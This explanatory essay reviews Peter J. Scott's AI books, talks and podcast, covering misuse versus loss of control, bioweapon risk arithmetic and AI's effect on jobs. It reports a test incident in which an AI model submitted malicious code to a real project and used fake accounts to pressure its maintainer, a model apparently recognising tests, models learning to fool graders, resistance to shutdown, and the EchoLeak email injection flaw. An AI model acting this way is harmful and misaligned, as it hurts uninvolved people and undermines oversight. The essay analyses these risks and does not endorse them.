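# Peter J. Scott on AI: "Crisis of Control" and the "Artificial Intelligence and You" podcast

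## Peter J. Scott's career and the ideas behind his work

Peter J. Scott is a software engineer, business coach and writer who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to people who do not build it. He studied computer science at Cambridge, then moved to California to work for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of the agency's robotic missions. He trained as a coach while working there. He has written two books on AI, *Crisis of Control* (2017) and *Artificial Intelligence and You* (2022). He also hosts a weekly podcast called "Artificial Intelligence and You", which began in 2020. He founded the Next Wave Institute, which teaches organisations about AI.

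Throughout this work, Scott asks whether humans can control the technology they create and its consequences, a problem he calls the crisis of control. His answer relies on human character at least as much as on engineering, and his career partly explains this emphasis. He is an educator, and his biographies list no AI research, so his arguments have to be judged on their reasoning.

### From spacecraft navigation to coaching

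Most of the public record of Scott's life consists of interviews and speaker biographies, and the biographies often repeat one another. SpeakerHub's *Peter Scott* lists his Cambridge years as 1980 to 1983. InformIT's *Peter Scott*, an author page on a technical bookseller's site, lists his degree as a Master of Arts in computer science. Cambridge awards that title to its own bachelor's graduates some years later without further study, so Scott probably did not take a separate postgraduate course.

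He started at JPL in the navigation section, which steers spacecraft to targets a billion miles away. He then moved to computing infrastructure, including the laboratory's cybersecurity. Simon Fraser University's *Peter Scott*, from 2023 or later, describes him as still contracting to JPL on enterprise architecture, which means planning how an organisation's computer systems fit together.

Accounts differ on how long Scott worked at the laboratory. Justin Grammens introduced him in *Peter Scott*, an interview from autumn 2022, as having spent 16 years there. Lopez Research's *Peter Scott On Challenges and Opportunities with AI* gives the figure as more than thirty years. A third account, from the podcast AI and the Future of Work, describes him as having "left NASA and switched careers" for his children's sake.

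The first two figures probably cover different periods. Scott told Grammens that he had gone on working for JPL as a remote contractor, and SpeakerHub's figure of over thirty years covers his time "as an employee and contractor", so the sixteen years are most likely his time on the staff. That fits the dates. If he joined soon after graduating in 1983, he would have left the staff around 2000, and InformIT records that by about 2004 he was running his own firm, Pacific System Design Technologies. The account of a career switch seems to compress these events. Scott does seem to have left the staff, but more than a decade before his first book on AI, and he kept the laboratory as a client.

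The firm sold training and programming in Perl, a language then common in web and systems work. Scott was lead author of *Perl Debugged* (2001), wrote *Perl Medic* (2004), and made a video course in 2009. So he had taught a technical subject for years before he took up AI.

Scott told Grammens that he began coaching partly as a reaction to being a computer programmer all day. He holds a coaching certificate from the International Coaching Federation and one in neuro-linguistic programming (NLP) from NLP's co-founder, John Grinder. NLP is a set of techniques from 1970s California meant to change how people think and behave by changing their language and mental imagery. Psychologists who have tested its central claims have mostly failed to confirm them. Scott nonetheless regards both coaching and NLP as vital to a successful future with AI, according to eSpeakers' *Peter Scott*. His view of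 coaching is much easier to defend, because helping worried employees through a change at work does not depend on NLP's theory of the mind.

### Why he joined the two fields

Scott tells the story of his turn to AI in much the same way each time. In a statement printed by The Quiet Warrior Show (2020), he described humanity as "on a collision course with AI" while "confusion and ignorance abounded". He thought people who work in human development could change that, but they did not know the technical issues. Then he had children, believed their future was in peril, and concluded he had the communication skills to help. He told Grammens two years later that he owed it to his children to do what he could.

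He also credits C. P. Snow, the British novelist and scientist who argued in a 1959 Cambridge lecture, *The Two Cultures*, that scientists and literary intellectuals could no longer talk to one another. Scott applies Snow's idea of a divide to software developers and the people who work on human development, and he considers a partnership between these two groups the key to the future.

Scott pointed Grammens to his podcast guests as evidence that the two are already coming together. Many combine neuroscience or cognitive science with machine learning, and others pair AI with philosophy or ethics. He said those subjects did not intersect in his world twenty years earlier.

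This evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because Scott chooses the guests. Psychology was also close to AI from the start. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s partly as models of human problem-solving, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took his first degree in experimental psychology. Academic cognitive science is also a long way from coaching. A neuroscientist who improves a learning algorithm has shown that the study of the brain is useful to AI, but this doesn't show whether coaches are useful to it.

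Scott's better argument for his own trade concerns what he calls agency, people's sense that they understand a change and have some say in where it takes them. He told Grammens that the heads of technology companies do not know where AI is going either, but they are driving the car, and the passengers in the back are the most afraid. He describes exploration as "when you visit the unknown" and disruption as "when the unknown visits you". In much of his work with businesses, he tries to move people from disruption towards exploration.

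The aim is humane, and a coach can plausibly help with it. But Scott's wording blurs the difference between having control and feeling in control. He spoke to Grammens of helping people "feel a sense of agency", and a person can feel that without having any influence over what an employer or an AI company decides.

### The terms, and the debate in 2017

Scott defines AI for a general audience as a machine doing something that a human could do but could not write down the steps for, and gives recognising a face as an example. He concedes that this definition covers only part of the field, but it shows why the old saying that computers only do what they are programmed to do is now misleading. Engineers train these systems on examples and often cannot explain how a system reaches its answer.

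Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Scott set a lower bar, telling Grammens that a machine with the general ability of a five-year-old would be enough, because people know how to teach a five-year-old. He placed AGI "an unknown distance off". Billions of dollars had gone into self-driving cars, he noted, yet full autonomy looked further away than ever, and image recognisers could mistake a poodle for an ostrich after someone added a little noise to the picture. He made these observations in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and they are now dated. Another of his points from that conversation has held up better. AI keeps doing things that people had assumed would need general intelligence, as when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, so the lack of AGI is a poor guide to what a machine will be able to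 do next.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The problem includes both chatbots that flatter their users and machines that seize power, though some researchers mainly have the second in mind. Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem since 2001, describes it in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* as shaping a powerful artificial mind "such that it does not kill everyone". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future.

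Scott's "crisis of control" covers two kinds of harm from AI, misuse and loss of control, and extends to other technologies. In misuse, people deliberately use a technology to attack others, as when a terrorist gets an AI's help in making a pathogen. In a loss of control, the makers of an AI system can no longer direct or stop it, which can cause harm that nobody intended. The two need different remedies. A perfectly obedient AI would remove the danger of losing control but would not prevent misuse, because it would also obey the terrorist.

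*Crisis of Control* came out on 6 February 2017, when this argument had only recently reached the public. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had done the most to popularize it with *Superintelligence* (2014), as Wonder Week's *The Threat of Superintelligence* (2018), a notice for a public event in Vancouver, acknowledges. Bostrom argued that we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, and that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, so its makers need a way to control it before they build it. In a 2016 TED talk, the writer Sam Harris raised the same worry and complained that most people could not muster an appropriate emotional response, as Davey reported in *Sam Harris TED Talk* (2016). Plenty of engineers thought the fear premature; Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared it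 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In January 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar, California, for a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They agreed on 23 principles, which ranged from research funding to strict safety measures for AI systems that improve themselves. The Asilomar Principles were not binding, but they showed that some people in the field shared the worry. *Crisis of Control* added to this debate by pairing the risk of AI takeover with that of terrorists' access to weapons of mass destruction, and by proposing a remedy that starts with human ethics.

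### Public work from 2017

Scott's main public work on AI, in order:

- 6 February 2017: Nitrosyncretic Press publishes *Crisis of Control*, at 258 pages.
- February 2020: Scott speaks on the future of AI to an all-party parliamentary group in the House of Lords, and gives a TEDx talk to a thousand people in Surrey, British Columbia.
- 22 June 2020: the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You* begins, with an episode in which Scott (2020) introduces himself and the subject. It had reached episode 281 by November 2025, according to TuneIn's *Artificial Intelligence and You* (2025).
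- July 2022: his second book on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and You*, comes out, with a focus on work and everyday life.
- July 2023: a TEDx talk on AI and empathy, which Scott counts as his third, goes online.

Scott's House of Lords talk was probably less grand than it sounds, since he was speaking to an all-party group, not giving evidence to a select committee. All-party groups are informal gatherings of members of both houses with a shared interest, and they have no official status in Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*. Scott's biographies do not name the group, but the all-party group on AI is the obvious candidate. Katie King, a marketing consultant in whose firm Scott was a partner, belonged to its task force, according to the show notes of Artificial Intelligence and You (2021).

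Scott has summarised his main concerns in short talks at TEDx events, which are local conferences run by volunteers under licence from TED. This account is based on published descriptions and show notes. His talk at TEDx Brighouse is titled *How Artificial SuperIntelligences May Destroy or Save the Human Race*, which is also the subtitle of his 2017 book. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, describes an unnamed talk that is probably this one. In it, Scott asks how an AI might cross "a threshold of awareness" and become an existential risk, and how people might train it to show or mimic human behaviour. His answer to the training question is meant as a wake-up call that everyone can act on. Awareness is an odd choice of threshold, because Bostrom's argument requires a machine with goals and the competence to pursue them, whether or not it is aware.

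The Surrey talk, *How to Save Us From Being Left Behind By AI*, is about the pace of life. A second description on Qwoted, which appears to match it, opens with the figure that people check their email and messages every six minutes on average, and warns that AI will push them to work even harder and faster. Scott then insists that humans are in a partnership with AI, not a duel, and that it forces them to decide what being human means. In the show notes to a later episode about the talk, he asks whether AI has set society on an unsustainable path and how people might get off it. The six-minute figure is about email and messages, so it supports the claim that technology in general has sped life up but doesn't show how much AI has contributed. The talk's title also weakens the partnership claim, because it suggests that AI is setting a pace people cannot keep up with.

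In the 2023 talk, recorded at Royal Roads University in British Columbia, Scott considers whether AI should be able to feel. In the show notes of Artificial Intelligence and You (2023), he grants that the suggestion may look like hubris, recklessness "and even cruelty", but argues that people's growing fear of AI stems from its lack of empathy. He draws on the history of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in it.

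That history is as much evidence against Scott's thesis as for it. ELIZA had no empathy, yet its users warmed to it, so people's feelings about a machine are a bad test of what the machine feels. Empathy also has two parts, recognizing what people feel and caring about them, and one can exist without the other. Con artists read other people's feelings well but don't share them, and an AI with only the first part would be more dangerous than one with neither. Scott presumably wants AI to care about people, but nobody knows how to build that or check for it. If someone did succeed, the charge of cruelty he raises would become serious, because a machine that can feel can presumably suffer.

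## "Crisis of Control": two dangers and a remedy in human ethics

Scott wanted machines with a moral sense well before his 2023 talk on empathy. In *Crisis of Control*, he proposed ethical AI as part of the answer to two dangers, which he explained to the US government's Voice of America in August 2017. He feared that technology would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of ordinary people, and that AI would cause a disaster through the networks connecting the world's infrastructure. He expected "a new utopia" if humanity got past both dangers, and thought the "destruction of the human race" was possible if it did not. This account is based on that interview and the publisher's summary, not on the book itself.

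### What each danger requires

The VOA interview and the publisher's summary of Scott's book describe the two dangers differently. In the interview, AI could give average people biological weapons, while the summary attributes that danger to "exponential advances in technology" in general. The summary's claim is sounder, because cheaper laboratory equipment would make an attack easier even if AI stopped improving. In the interview, a person causes the infrastructure disaster, "accidentally or deliberately", whereas in the summary AIs "could take over our infrastructure" without a person being responsible.

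Scott's two dangers do not match the division between misuse and loss of control. Making a virus in a garage is misuse, but an infrastructure disaster could result from misuse, loss of control or an accident, depending on who or what starts it.

For misuse to end in catastrophe, three things have to be true:

1. Technology reduces the skill, money and materials that an attack needs until many people could carry one out.
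2. Some of those people want to.
3. Police, regulators and other defenders fail to stop them or to limit the harm.

Loss of control needs a different set:

1. An AI system is capable enough, and connected to enough of the world, to do great damage.
2. It acts in a way its makers did not intend.
3. The makers cannot stop it in time.

Using AI to black out a city requires only a tool that follows instructions, while an AI takeover requires all three of the loss-of-control premises to hold. In 2017, no AI system came close to meeting the first. Scott expected that one eventually would, because machines could learn to program and maintain machines. When they do, he told VOA, it "will transform the world in an instant", because they will work so much faster than people. He thought this might be 10 or 50 years away.

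That argument supports the premise about capability and gives some reason to think humans would react too slowly, but it gives no reason to think the machine would act against its makers' intentions. That claim depends on Bostrom's separate point that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to resist being switched off.

Accidents require much less. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights, without any involvement from an attacker or an AI. Scott was right that tightly connected systems can fail together. But people got those computers working again, most within days, and a disaster on the scale he had in mind would have to be one they could not repair.

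### The virus in the garage

Scott's example of the weapons danger was that "someone in their garage could create a killer virus" and kill millions. The White House had already warned in 2002 of "catastrophic technologies in the hands of the embittered few", a line that appears in Gizmodo's *Could a Single Individual Really Destroy the World?* In the same article, the futurist Philippe van Nedervelde calls the trend "Asymmetric Destructive Capability", meaning that as technology advances, people can destroy more with fewer resources.

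A simple calculation, which is not Scott's own, illustrates why this worries people. Suppose each person with access to such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year. If 1,000 people have access, the expected rate is an average of one attack every thousand years. If 100 million people have access, it is 100 attacks a year, even though each person is no more likely to attack than before.

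The calculation leaves out whether the attacks work. A fuller version is:

expected successful attacks = people with access × chance that each one attacks × chance that an attack works

If one attempt in 10,000 works, those 100 attempts a year produce one success a century. If AI raises the success rate to one in 100, they produce one a year. Most of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about this success rate and what counts as access.

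A reader who commented under VOA's article objected that an average person would first have to understand what the AI was telling them, and would then need equipment and usable biological material. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, supports this objection. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts at biological attacks failed.

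Recent research suggests that AI has closed the gap in knowledge faster than the gap in practical skill. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote hard questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, some with the internet alone and some with AI models as well. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against about 7% of the group without it, which is no real difference, but the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

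The laboratory trial is the more relevant of the two, since an attacker has to make something, not just answer questions about it. But it used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. AI companies were already cautious in mid-2025. That May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon.

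Defences improve too, though often more slowly than an epidemic spreads. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but people outside the trials couldn't get it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of that time, and AI that speeds up vaccine design does little to shorten either.

Scott's argument also leaves a gap between killing millions of people and destroying the human race, since an attack could do the first without coming close to the second. The economist Noah Smith, who distinguishes the two, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in March 2026 that he had recently put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, and of a collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%, but that his estimate had since gone up. His reason was that "a genie is more dangerous than a god", and he expects AI to be a genie first. A genie grants the wishes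 of whoever holds the lamp, so people can misuse it, whereas a god acts on its own.

Smith was less worried in 2023. He recalls in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, that he had argued language models could only talk. He reasoned that they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching people how, for example by educating bioterrorists. Smith now takes this second possibility, which is Scott's garage scenario, more seriously.

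In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord rated Scott's two dangers as more likely to cause an existential catastrophe within a century than any other specific threat he considered, putting the chance at one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. He was still discussing both in November 2025, in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, where the interviewer reminded him that he had once called the case for AI risk "clearly speculative". Ord's figures are carefully reasoned guesses that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes. Still, Scott picked the same two threats before Ord, who is one of the most careful writers on the subject.

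### Disaster through the network

Scott's warning about deliberate attacks on infrastructure has come true in part. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). CyberScoop reported in November that the centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

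So AI has changed the number of attacks more than what an attack can do. This roughly matches the arithmetic above, with more people able to attack and most attempts still failing. It is some way short of the disaster Scott described.

The best recent evidence on loss of control comes from an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In July, during a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being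 tested more often, so recognising the test may explain part of the improvement.

The testers had left internet access on and switched the usual cyber safeguards off, so the incident does not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. It still strongly supports the premise that an AI can act in ways its makers did not intend, the part of the argument that Scott left to others in 2017. It is much weaker evidence that people could not stop such a system, because the model was working on one software project and controlled nothing that people depend on.

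### The study of the human heart

Scott thought that rules for AI, such as the Asilomar Principles, would not be enough. He told VOA that the world needed "a new renaissance of the study of the human heart" to deal with both intelligent machines and the people who could do terrible things with them. He expected that, with enough attention and money, the next revolution would be in "human consciousness". He hoped that professions that "repair wounds in the human heart" would work with an ethical AI. Together they would develop medicines faster and cure cancer and ageing, and the AI might teach people something about psychology, philosophy and ethics. Humans could then share the planet with "a new species of silicon beings" far more intelligent than they are.

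He did not say exactly how healing people would prevent a catastrophe, but his argument seems to be that people whose wounds have healed are less likely to want to kill strangers, and that people who understand themselves better will build better machines.

The first part is an attempt to lower the second factor in the calculation, the chance that each person attacks. In the example, 100 million people with access produced 100 attempted attacks a year. To reduce this to one every thousand years by moral improvement alone, each person's annual chance of attacking would have to fall from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. No therapy or education has ever had an effect of that size on violence, and the people most likely to attack are probably among the least likely to ask for help. Restricting access to dangerous materials instead reduces the number of people who could attack, and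 it does not depend on anyone's character.

Time is also a problem, because moral change across a whole society usually takes generations, while AI models improve within months. The best reply on Scott's behalf is that a small profession can change its conduct much faster. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments on recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. Most of their colleagues complied, and in early 1975 they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, where the 2017 AI meeting was also held. Perhaps a few thousand people build the most advanced AI systems, so a change of heart among them is conceivable.

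But in the same decade, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A norm that most people follow may not be enough when one group can do so much damage by breaking it. This is why many people who share Scott's worry look instead to institutions, which can restrain people whose ethics have not changed. Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist who worked on AI in the early 2010s, agrees with Scott that the underlying problem is how civilisation develops alongside its technology, and that AI is only one case of it. But he asks whether humanity has the ideas and institutions to avert the risks.

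The idea that better people will build better machines runs into a technical difficulty. Engineers train an AI rather than programming its aims directly, and training can produce aims that nobody chose. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, argues in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that small deviations from the trainers' aims can become large ones as an AI gets smarter. In his interview, Ord linked deceptive behaviour in AI systems to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results. A model that is rewarded when it fools whoever grades its work learns to fool them, even if its developers are kind.

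Scott has a reasonable reply to this. Good character cannot replace technical work, but it affects whether developers do that work, delay a release when a test goes badly, and tell the public what they found. Qwoted's description of the wake-up call in his talk on superintelligence suggests a second argument, presumably that AI learns from what people do, so people should set it a better example.

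This idea has some merit, since language models do learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But a model can learn what people consider right without acting on it. When the UK institute's staff asked Claude Mythos 5 separately about attacks like the one it had carried out, its answers often described them as harmful. The model had evidently learned the moral judgement but carried out the attack anyway, and it is not obvious that training it on kinder writing would have changed that.

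The ethical AI partner has a deeper problem because it assumes that people know how to build a reliably ethical superintelligence, which is the hardest part of the control problem it is meant to solve. Publicity for the book on Spreaker's *Rob McConnell Interviews Peter J Scott* used chess to illustrate the partnership, claiming that the best player was a human paired with a computer. That had been true in the 2000s, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, which is a bad sign for a partnership with machines "many times more intelligent than us".

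Even an ethical superintelligence might not be under human control. On another episode of Clearer Thinking, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes aligned AI from controlled AI by comparing the first to parents and the second to employees. Loving parents want what is good for their toddler, but the toddler does not control them. An employer can direct an employee who has different aims. Scott's silicon beings sound much more like the parents. If so, the answer to his question about "whether we can control what we create" is no even in his utopia, and humanity would depend on the machines' good will.

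### How Scott's emphasis changed

By 2020 Scott was describing the book in milder terms. In the notes to the first episode of his podcast, he said he had written it because AI was reshaping the workplace and preparing the way for "social and economic upheaval", and he did not mention terrorists or takeovers. The blurb for his 2022 book opens with a complaint about "sensationalism" over AI, although Scott still lists "a future coexistence with superintelligent machines" among the challenges ahead.

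This could mean that he had become less worried, or only that he had learned what audiences would listen to. His April 2025 notes to an Artificial Intelligence and You interview with Seth Baum, who directs an institute that studies global catastrophes, give some support to the second explanation. Scott wrote that he had to be careful when discussing catastrophic risks with most audiences, because people new to them can find them depressing. He added that the gloom wears off as people spend longer with the subject, and he welcomed this. That is good for someone who has to work on the problem, but people also get used to dangers that have not shrunk, so feeling calmer is not evidence that the risk has fallen.

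He kept returning to the subject. Episode 192 of the podcast, from early 2024, is titled "Re-evaluating Existential Risk From AI" and appears to have had no guest, based on the episode list on Podbean, a podcast hosting site. It is unclear from the title whether he raised or lowered his estimate of the risk. In the notes to another episode, he described complexity as a possible existential risk "in itself", with AI as one of the technologies that increase it. That is a third kind of danger, since a system can become too complicated for anyone to manage even if no terrorist or disobedient machine is involved.

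In July 2025 Scott recorded a joint episode, number 267 of his podcast, with David Wood and Calum Chace, who host the London Futurists podcast. According to Artificial Intelligence and You, they discussed AI agents, safety and security, social cohesion and the decentralisation of control. The further reading in London Futurists' *AI agents, AI safety, and AI boycotts* is mostly about harms that had happened or nearly happened. One item describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email nobody had to click on. Others cover vaccine misinformation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, and the 2025 riots in Ballymena, Northern Ireland.

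Another item is about protesters who accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise on AI safety, which fits the boycotts in the episode's title. A boycott tries to change what companies do by threatening their income, which is a very different remedy from a renaissance of the human heart. It would give the public some leverage, whereas coaching may only make them feel they have it. The published notes do not record whether Scott supports a boycott.

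They do not give his position on decentralising control either, and his 2017 argument makes that a hard question. Wood writes on his blog, dw2, about the "Oligarch Control Problem", his name for the danger from the small number of people who will control AI systems close to AGI. He thinks it deserves as much attention as the danger from misaligned superintelligence. Spreading control more widely would make those few people less powerful, but it would also give more people access, and Scott's fear about the virus in the garage was that too many people would have access.

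## Automation, jobs and the advice in "Artificial Intelligence and You"

Scott's 2017 warning about jobs, like his other fears about AI, was based on machines becoming able to do knowledge work. He told VOA that in earlier technological revolutions, people who lost their jobs to machines could move up to knowledge work. Once machines can do that too, he saw no higher step for people to move to, and he found it "very hard to see" what new basis for employment there could be when machines think as well as people do. He estimated that this would happen in 10 or 50 years, which would be 2027 or 2067.

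### Whether new work will appear

Economists usually answer that automation creates jobs as well as destroying them. David Autor of MIT and his colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Automation can also make goods cheaper, which can increase sales so much that an industry needs more workers. British textile makers hired far more people as machines spread through the mills, and employment in the industry fell only generations later.

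The effect of higher sales comes down to a simple product:

labour needed = units sold × labour per unit

If a machine halves the labour in a shirt and people buy three times as many shirts, the industry needs 50% more labour. If the machine cuts the labour to zero, the industry needs none, however many shirts people buy. Scott was talking about machines that do the whole job, so the history of the textile mills does not refute him. New occupations help only if machines cannot learn them just as fast. In *A World Without Work*, a Gresham College lecture, the economist Daniel Susskind also grants that past fears of automation proved wrong, but explains how work could still run short.

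By 2022 Scott was making part of the economists' case himself. DeepMind's AlphaFold had just predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, whereas scientists had previously worked out about 190,000, and he told Grammens that this was bound to create entire new industries. He also gave the example of people who had found new work selling their skill at wording requests to image generators. Scott thought they had a first-mover advantage, but it soon shrank because newer models follow plain requests.

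Noah Smith raised a harder objection in a 2024 blog post, arguing that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. Computing power is limited, so its owners will use it where it earns most. Suppose an hour of AI time produces $1,000 of drug design or $50 of bookkeeping, and a person produces $20 of bookkeeping an hour. As long as there is enough drug design to do, the owner will leave the bookkeeping to the person. But this depends on AI time staying scarce. If an hour of it costs only $1, AI can do the person's hour of bookkeeping for 40 cents, so that is all the person's hour is worth.

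Some customers will pay for a person's work anyway. Scott told Grammens that concertgoers want to know about the composer, whereas nobody watching a film asks who wrote the music behind a scene, which AI could easily write. The distinction is useful for sorting creative jobs but not comforting, since many composers earn their living from background music.

A reader who commented on the VOA article thought that someone with technical training would still have to understand what the AI was telling them. Scott argued that looking after the machines is also knowledge work, so the machines would learn to do it too. Programming has since provided a partial test. Anthropic said in an October 2026 filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's new code in September, according to Infobae. That is close to the early end of Scott's range. But Anthropic's engineers still direct and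 review the work, as the reader expected, and the instant transformation Scott predicted has not followed. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

### Executives before therapists

Scott expected AI to replace chief executives, technology chiefs and finance chiefs early, before therapists and psychologists, whose work needs sensory skills and an understanding of the mind that comes from human experience. He had some reason to think so, because roboticists have known since the 1980s that abstract reasoning is often easier to automate than the perception and movement that small children manage without effort.

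But therapy is mostly conversation, and language models turned out to be good at conversation. Scott told Grammens in 2022 that businesses were already selling AI therapists, which people could talk to at three in the morning, when their usual therapist might not answer the phone. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot improved much more than people on a waiting list. The trial did not compare the chatbot with human therapists, so it doesn't show that therapists are replaceable, but it is some evidence against ranking their job among the last to be automated.

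Chief executives still have their jobs. AI can do much of their analysis, but a board wants a person it can hold responsible and, if necessary, sack. Executives also decide which jobs to automate, and few will automate their own first.

The clearest losses so far are among beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to follow employment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. Higher interest rates also reduced hiring in that period, especially in technology. In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption across the whole labour market. Both studies can be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

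If the pattern lasts, Scott was worried about the wrong stage of people's careers. They may struggle to get entry-level jobs, whereas he feared they would have no higher-level jobs to move up to. A profession that stops hiring beginners will also have too few experts later.

### Visiting the unknown

*Artificial Intelligence and You*, Scott's 2022 book, is for people facing these changes with no background in AI. According to Goodreads, its three questions are what AI is, why it will affect the reader, and how to "survive and thrive" through the revolution. The publisher's summary on the same page forecasts both job losses and "unprecedented abundance", but leaves open who will receive that abundance, an important question for anyone who loses a job. This account of Scott's practical advice relies on his interviews, not the text of the book.

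Much of that advice comes from Scott's contrast between visiting the unknown (exploration) and being visited by it (disruption). The same AI accounting system can be exploration for a bookkeeper who tries it a year before her employer buys it, and disruption for a colleague who first hears of it on the day it arrives. The first bookkeeper has no say in the purchase, but she does have some real control, because she has had a year to retrain, look for another job or become the person who runs the system.

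Scott told Josh Friedeman, the host of a leadership podcast, that waiting for the future to arrive would be painful. The undated Podbean notes credit Scott with two TEDx talks, so the interview probably took place before his third went online in July 2023. He asked listeners to consider how ready they were for technology to disrupt what they cared about, in business and at home. He also suggested that leaders ask themselves what they would keep doing even if a machine did it faster, better and more cheaply.

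That last question is a good way to find out what a person enjoys or believes in, but not what anyone will pay for, so an employee could answer it honestly and still be out of work.

Friedeman's notes also include the more doubtful advice that leaders should take themselves out of decisions about business analytics because AI will do that work. In the same interview Scott warned that AI amplifies biases in its data, and he told Grammens that it lets people "make the same mistakes only faster and at scale". A leader who follows the advice would therefore still need someone to check the results.

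### The adjuster, the supermarket and the sink

Scott gave Grammens the example of car insurance. Some insurers let customers photograph a damaged car with a phone, and an AI assesses the damage and settles the claim on the spot. An adjuster's skill at judging the size of a dent then loses its value. But adjusters also know how to deal with customers, so Scott advised moving them into roles where that matters.

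This is sensible advice for an employer, but it won't save every adjuster's job. Suppose 100 adjusters spend 70% of their time on estimates and 30% on customers. Once AI does the estimates, there is enough work left for 30 of them, unless the insurer gives customers more attention. Customers who are paid within minutes may not want more attention. Disputed and distressing claims will still need experienced people, but adjusters used to get that experience from routine claims.

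His advice to a supermarket chain was bleaker. Walmart can afford to build one AI system and use it across the whole company, with all its data, so a competitor with less data is "in trouble". The competitor should look for a large dataset that nobody else in the industry has. If there isn't one, it may need an exit plan, and its most valuable asset may be its real estate.

That argument still works for predicting what shoppers will buy, where Walmart's sales records are an advantage. It is weaker for office work, because a small chain can rent the same language model as Walmart to answer customers' emails.

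Scott's figures for how much data AI needs were unreliable from the start. He told Grammens that it needs hundreds of thousands of data points, preferably millions, but Friedeman's notes put the minimum at about 10,000, and preferably 100,000. The amount depends on the task and on whether someone else has already trained the model. OpenAI had shown in 2020 that its language model GPT-3 could learn some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of text, but the businesses that use the model don't have to supply that text. Scott also advised companies to look for work in which people draw conclusions from limited data, since AI could not cope with that "at the moment". He was wise to qualify this advice, which is no longer safe.

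About a week before the interview, Tesla had shown a humanoid prototype carrying packages around an office and watering plants. Scott complained that the company had not explained what people would use it for. As a test, he wanted to see a robot replace a P-trap, the bent pipe under a sink that holds water to keep out sewer gas.

This is a good test because it can't be faked in a stage demonstration. The robot would have to work in a cramped cupboard it had never seen, loosen a corroded nut without cracking the pipe, and detect whether the new joint dripped. Household robots were still well short of this in October 2025, when 1X began taking orders for its robot Neo and said that human operators would steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Even a robot that passes will not threaten plumbers' jobs until calling it out costs less than calling out a plumber.

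### What became of his forecasts

Scott told Grammens in autumn 2022 that a car able to drive itself anywhere, which engineers call Level 5, might need general intelligence, and that if so it was probably more than five years off. He may yet be right about Level 5, since the five years end in autumn 2027. But a taxi service needs only Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within set limits, such as one part of a city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened such a service to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

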